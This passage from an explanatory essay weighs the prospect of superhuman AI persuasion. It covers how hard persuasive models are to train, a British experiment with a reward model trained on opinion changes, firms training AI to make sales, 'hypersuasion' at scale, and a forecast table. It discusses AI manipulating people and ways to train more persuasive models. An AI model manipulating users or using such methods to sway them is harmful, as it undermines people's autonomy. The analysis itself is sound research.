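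Training may be the more serious obstacle. A computer can check a mathematical proof in seconds, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn which attempts worked. A persuader's success is much harder to see, because people differ so much. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for people's earlier opinions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two versions of a model, researchers would need this many conversations with each version:

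n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 ÷ 1)² ≈ 3,500

They would have to wait months to find out which version had the more lasting effect.

This makes training slow and expensive, but still possible. The reward model in the large British experiment was trained on real changes of opinion and made models more persuasive, though it helped commercial ones much less. Hackenburg and colleagues did not publish most of their transcripts, partly because others could train persuasive models on transcripts labeled with their results. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect far more data than a university, such as which replies lead to a sale. It would probably find it easier to train an AI to make an immediate sale than to win a customer's loyalty for years.

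### Influence without greater skill

AI could have more influence than any human persuader without being more skilled, by holding far more conversations. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the word "hypersuasion" for AI influence that is relentless, cheap, available everywhere and tailored to each user. Most of these features concern scale and persistence, so a limit on skill would largely not affect them.

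In a related argument, *Sophistry on steroids?* accepts that AI is roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts but warns that a few powerful actors could still come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on when discussing moral and political issues. Someone could therefore reject the idea of superhuman persuasion and still worry about AI persuasion, although limited attention would remain an obstacle to it.

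### What would settle the forecast?

Some future results would make a high ceiling more or less likely, although each could have another explanation.

| Observation | Supports | Another possible explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New models keep changing opinions more, at the same speed and length | A high ceiling | The newer participants are easier to persuade |
| Persuasion stops improving while models get better at other work | A low ceiling | The rating scale has little room left at the top |
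| An AI outsells a firm's best salespeople to the same kind of customers for a year | A high ceiling | The AI is always available and its rivals sleep |
| People who often meet persuasive AI become harder to persuade | A low ceiling | They have already heard the best arguments |

None of today's measures can show whether AI could exceed the human range of persuasive ability. They test current models, mostly for a few minutes, and no experiment has compared AI with a persuader of Clinton's standing. Because tests rank models so differently, steady progress in text chats would be a poor guide to progress in diplomacy or movement-building.

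Linch considers superhuman persuasion reasonably likely in the near future, but now thinks it is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can do all AI research by itself. Linch changed this part of the forecast because of reports that AI was greatly speeding up AI research, not because of any persuasion test.
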